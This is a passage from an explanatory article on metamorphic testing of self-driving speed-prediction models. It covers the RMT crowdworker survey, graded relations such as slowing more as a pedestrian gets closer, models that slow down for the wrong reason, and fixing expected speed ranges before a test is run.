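The opposite mistake occurred at a red light. *AutoMT* added the light, the model predicted a lower speed, and this was enough to pass under the relation. The drivers expected the car to stop, as the traffic rule requires. The researchers explain that models of this type rarely predict a speed of zero because of biases in their training data. The behaviour is still a fault, since a car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h runs the light.

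### What the older survey found

Deng and colleagues had run a larger survey to evaluate RMT, their tool for turning written rules into tests. They recruited 64 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded the three with less than a year of driving experience. The workers saw 345 image pairs with predictions by VGG16 and rated each new prediction from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable), without knowing whether it violated a rule.

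The survey results do not support the researchers' conclusion that the violations were likely to be real errors. For most of the rules, the median rating of the violating predictions was 6, so the workers usually found them reasonable. The two exceptions were the rules that steering should stay the same when trees replace buildings and that the car should slow down at night. Violations of these had average ratings of about 4 and 5, which is neutral to slightly reasonable.

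Deng and colleagues suggest that the high ratings are due to the small number of violations in the sample. For the pedestrian rules, violations made up only 5.36 percent of the sampled cases, possibly as few as 3 out of 56. A sample this small is a good reason to distrust the high ratings, but the ratings are still not evidence that the violations were errors. The researchers acknowledge that they did not balance the sample and plan to do so in future work.

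They also write that predictions satisfying the rules had a lower average rating than those violating them, which would mean that the workers preferred the violations. Since the researchers present this as support for their conclusion, they may have swapped the two groups by mistake.

The 5.36 percent figure also suggests that the survey did not test the stricter pedestrian rule, which requires the car to slow by at least 30 percent. VGG16 violated that rule on 95.7 percent of the full set of images, so nearly all of a random sample should have been violations. The researchers probably classified these pairs by the weaker rule, which accepts any reduction in speed.

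### The right change for the wrong reason

A model can slow down when it should without responding to the danger. For example, it may predict low speeds for dark images because many of the dark images in its training data came from slow city streets. It would then pass a test that requires a lower speed at night, although it has learned nothing about how far the headlights reach. Deng and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their pedestrian rule, since passing the test does not prove that the model slowed down because it detected the pedestrian.

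The table compares two hypothetical models on a dry road. One responds to sight distance and the other to brightness.

| Image | Stopping speed | Model that responds to sight distance | Model that responds to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright day, 60 m of sight | 82 km/h | 82 km/h | 82 km/h |
| Night, 45 m of sight | 68 km/h | 68 km/h | 52 km/h |
| Night, equally dark, 30 m of sight | 52 km/h | 52 km/h | 52 km/h |
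| Darkened day image, 60 m of sight | 82 km/h | 82 km/h | 52 km/h |
| Bright fog, 30 m of sight | 52 km/h | 52 km/h | 82 km/h |

Both models slow down at night, so both satisfy a directional relation. The darkened day image distinguishes them because it lowers the brightness without hiding any of the road. The reason for slowing matters because in bright fog, when only 30 m of road is visible, the second model drives at 82 km/h (last row).

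A graded test can also expose the wrong reason. It increases the danger in steps and requires the response to grow with it. The two night images in the table form such a test. The second model fails it because it drives at the same speed with a sight distance of 30 m as with 45 m.

RMT has a graded rule for pedestrians. The speed must fall when a pedestrian appears at the roadside and fall further when the pedestrian is closer. If v₁ is the predicted speed without the pedestrian, v₂ the speed with the pedestrian far away and v₃ the speed with the pedestrian close, the requirement is

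v₁ > v₂ > v₃

RMT also applies this idea to a speed limit sign. The table shows how often each network failed the simple and graded versions.

| Rule | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for a pedestrian | 55.3% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Slow down more when the pedestrian is closer | 71.3% | 34.3% | 22.1% |
| Slow down for a speed limit sign | 57.4% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Slow down more when the sign is closer | 78.5% | 56.3% | 59.5% |

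The increase for VGG16 suggests that many of its passes under the simple rules were not proper responses to the pedestrian or the sign. Part of the increase, however, occurs because the graded rule is harder to pass by chance. A model with random predictions would fail the simple rule half the time but the graded rule five times out of six, because only one of the six possible orders of three speeds is correct. The simple and graded pedestrian tests also used different numbers of images.

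The graded rule for signs is also doubtful. A car that has already slowed to the speed limit while the sign is far away has no reason to slow further as it approaches the sign. The pedestrian rule has a similar exception, since a car that has already stopped cannot go slower.

The way the tester makes the images can also make a graded test misleading. RMT makes the pedestrian appear closer by pasting the cut-out figure lower in the picture. A model might respond to any object in that position, so the tester should also paste in a harmless object of the same size, such as a litter bin. If the predicted speed falls just as much for the bin, the test has not shown that the model recognises pedestrians.

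### When "it was adapting" becomes an excuse

Defenders of invariance tests can object that allowing for adaptation makes failures too easy to explain away. A developer can say that a car that stopped on a fast road in drizzle was being careful, or that a car kept its speed in snow because the snow was light. Requiring the same output rules out these excuses, and in tests of steering it has exposed errors that no change in the weather could justify.

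The worry that testers will excuse a fault as a correct adaptation is justified if they explain the behaviour only after seeing the result. Duque-Torres and colleagues assume that a metamorphic relation does not apply to a program that always violates it, which automates the same excuse.

To tell a correct adaptation from a fault, the tester must write down the expected change before running the model. For a wet road with 30 m of visibility, the tester might require a speed between 30 and 43 km/h, unless traffic or a lower speed limit requires the car to go slower. A car that slows from 65 to 43 km/h then passes, and one that stays at 65 or stops fails. A developer whose car fails can still dispute the range, but not whether the car met it.

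A range written in advance can still be wrong. *AutoMT* fixed its expected behaviours before the test, and the drivers still had good grounds to object at the red light. When a relation is found to be wrong, the tester should correct it and apply the new version to every model, including those that had passed. The tester should then test the corrected relation on new images, because it may fit only the cases that prompted the correction.

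A developer could also choose a range so wide that nothing fails. The developer can catch this by first trying the rule on deliberately bad models, such as one that always drives at 82 km/h and one that stops whenever the picture changes. Both models fail with the range of 30 to 43 km/h, but both pass with a range of 0 to 82 km/h, so the wider range is useless as a test of adaptation.
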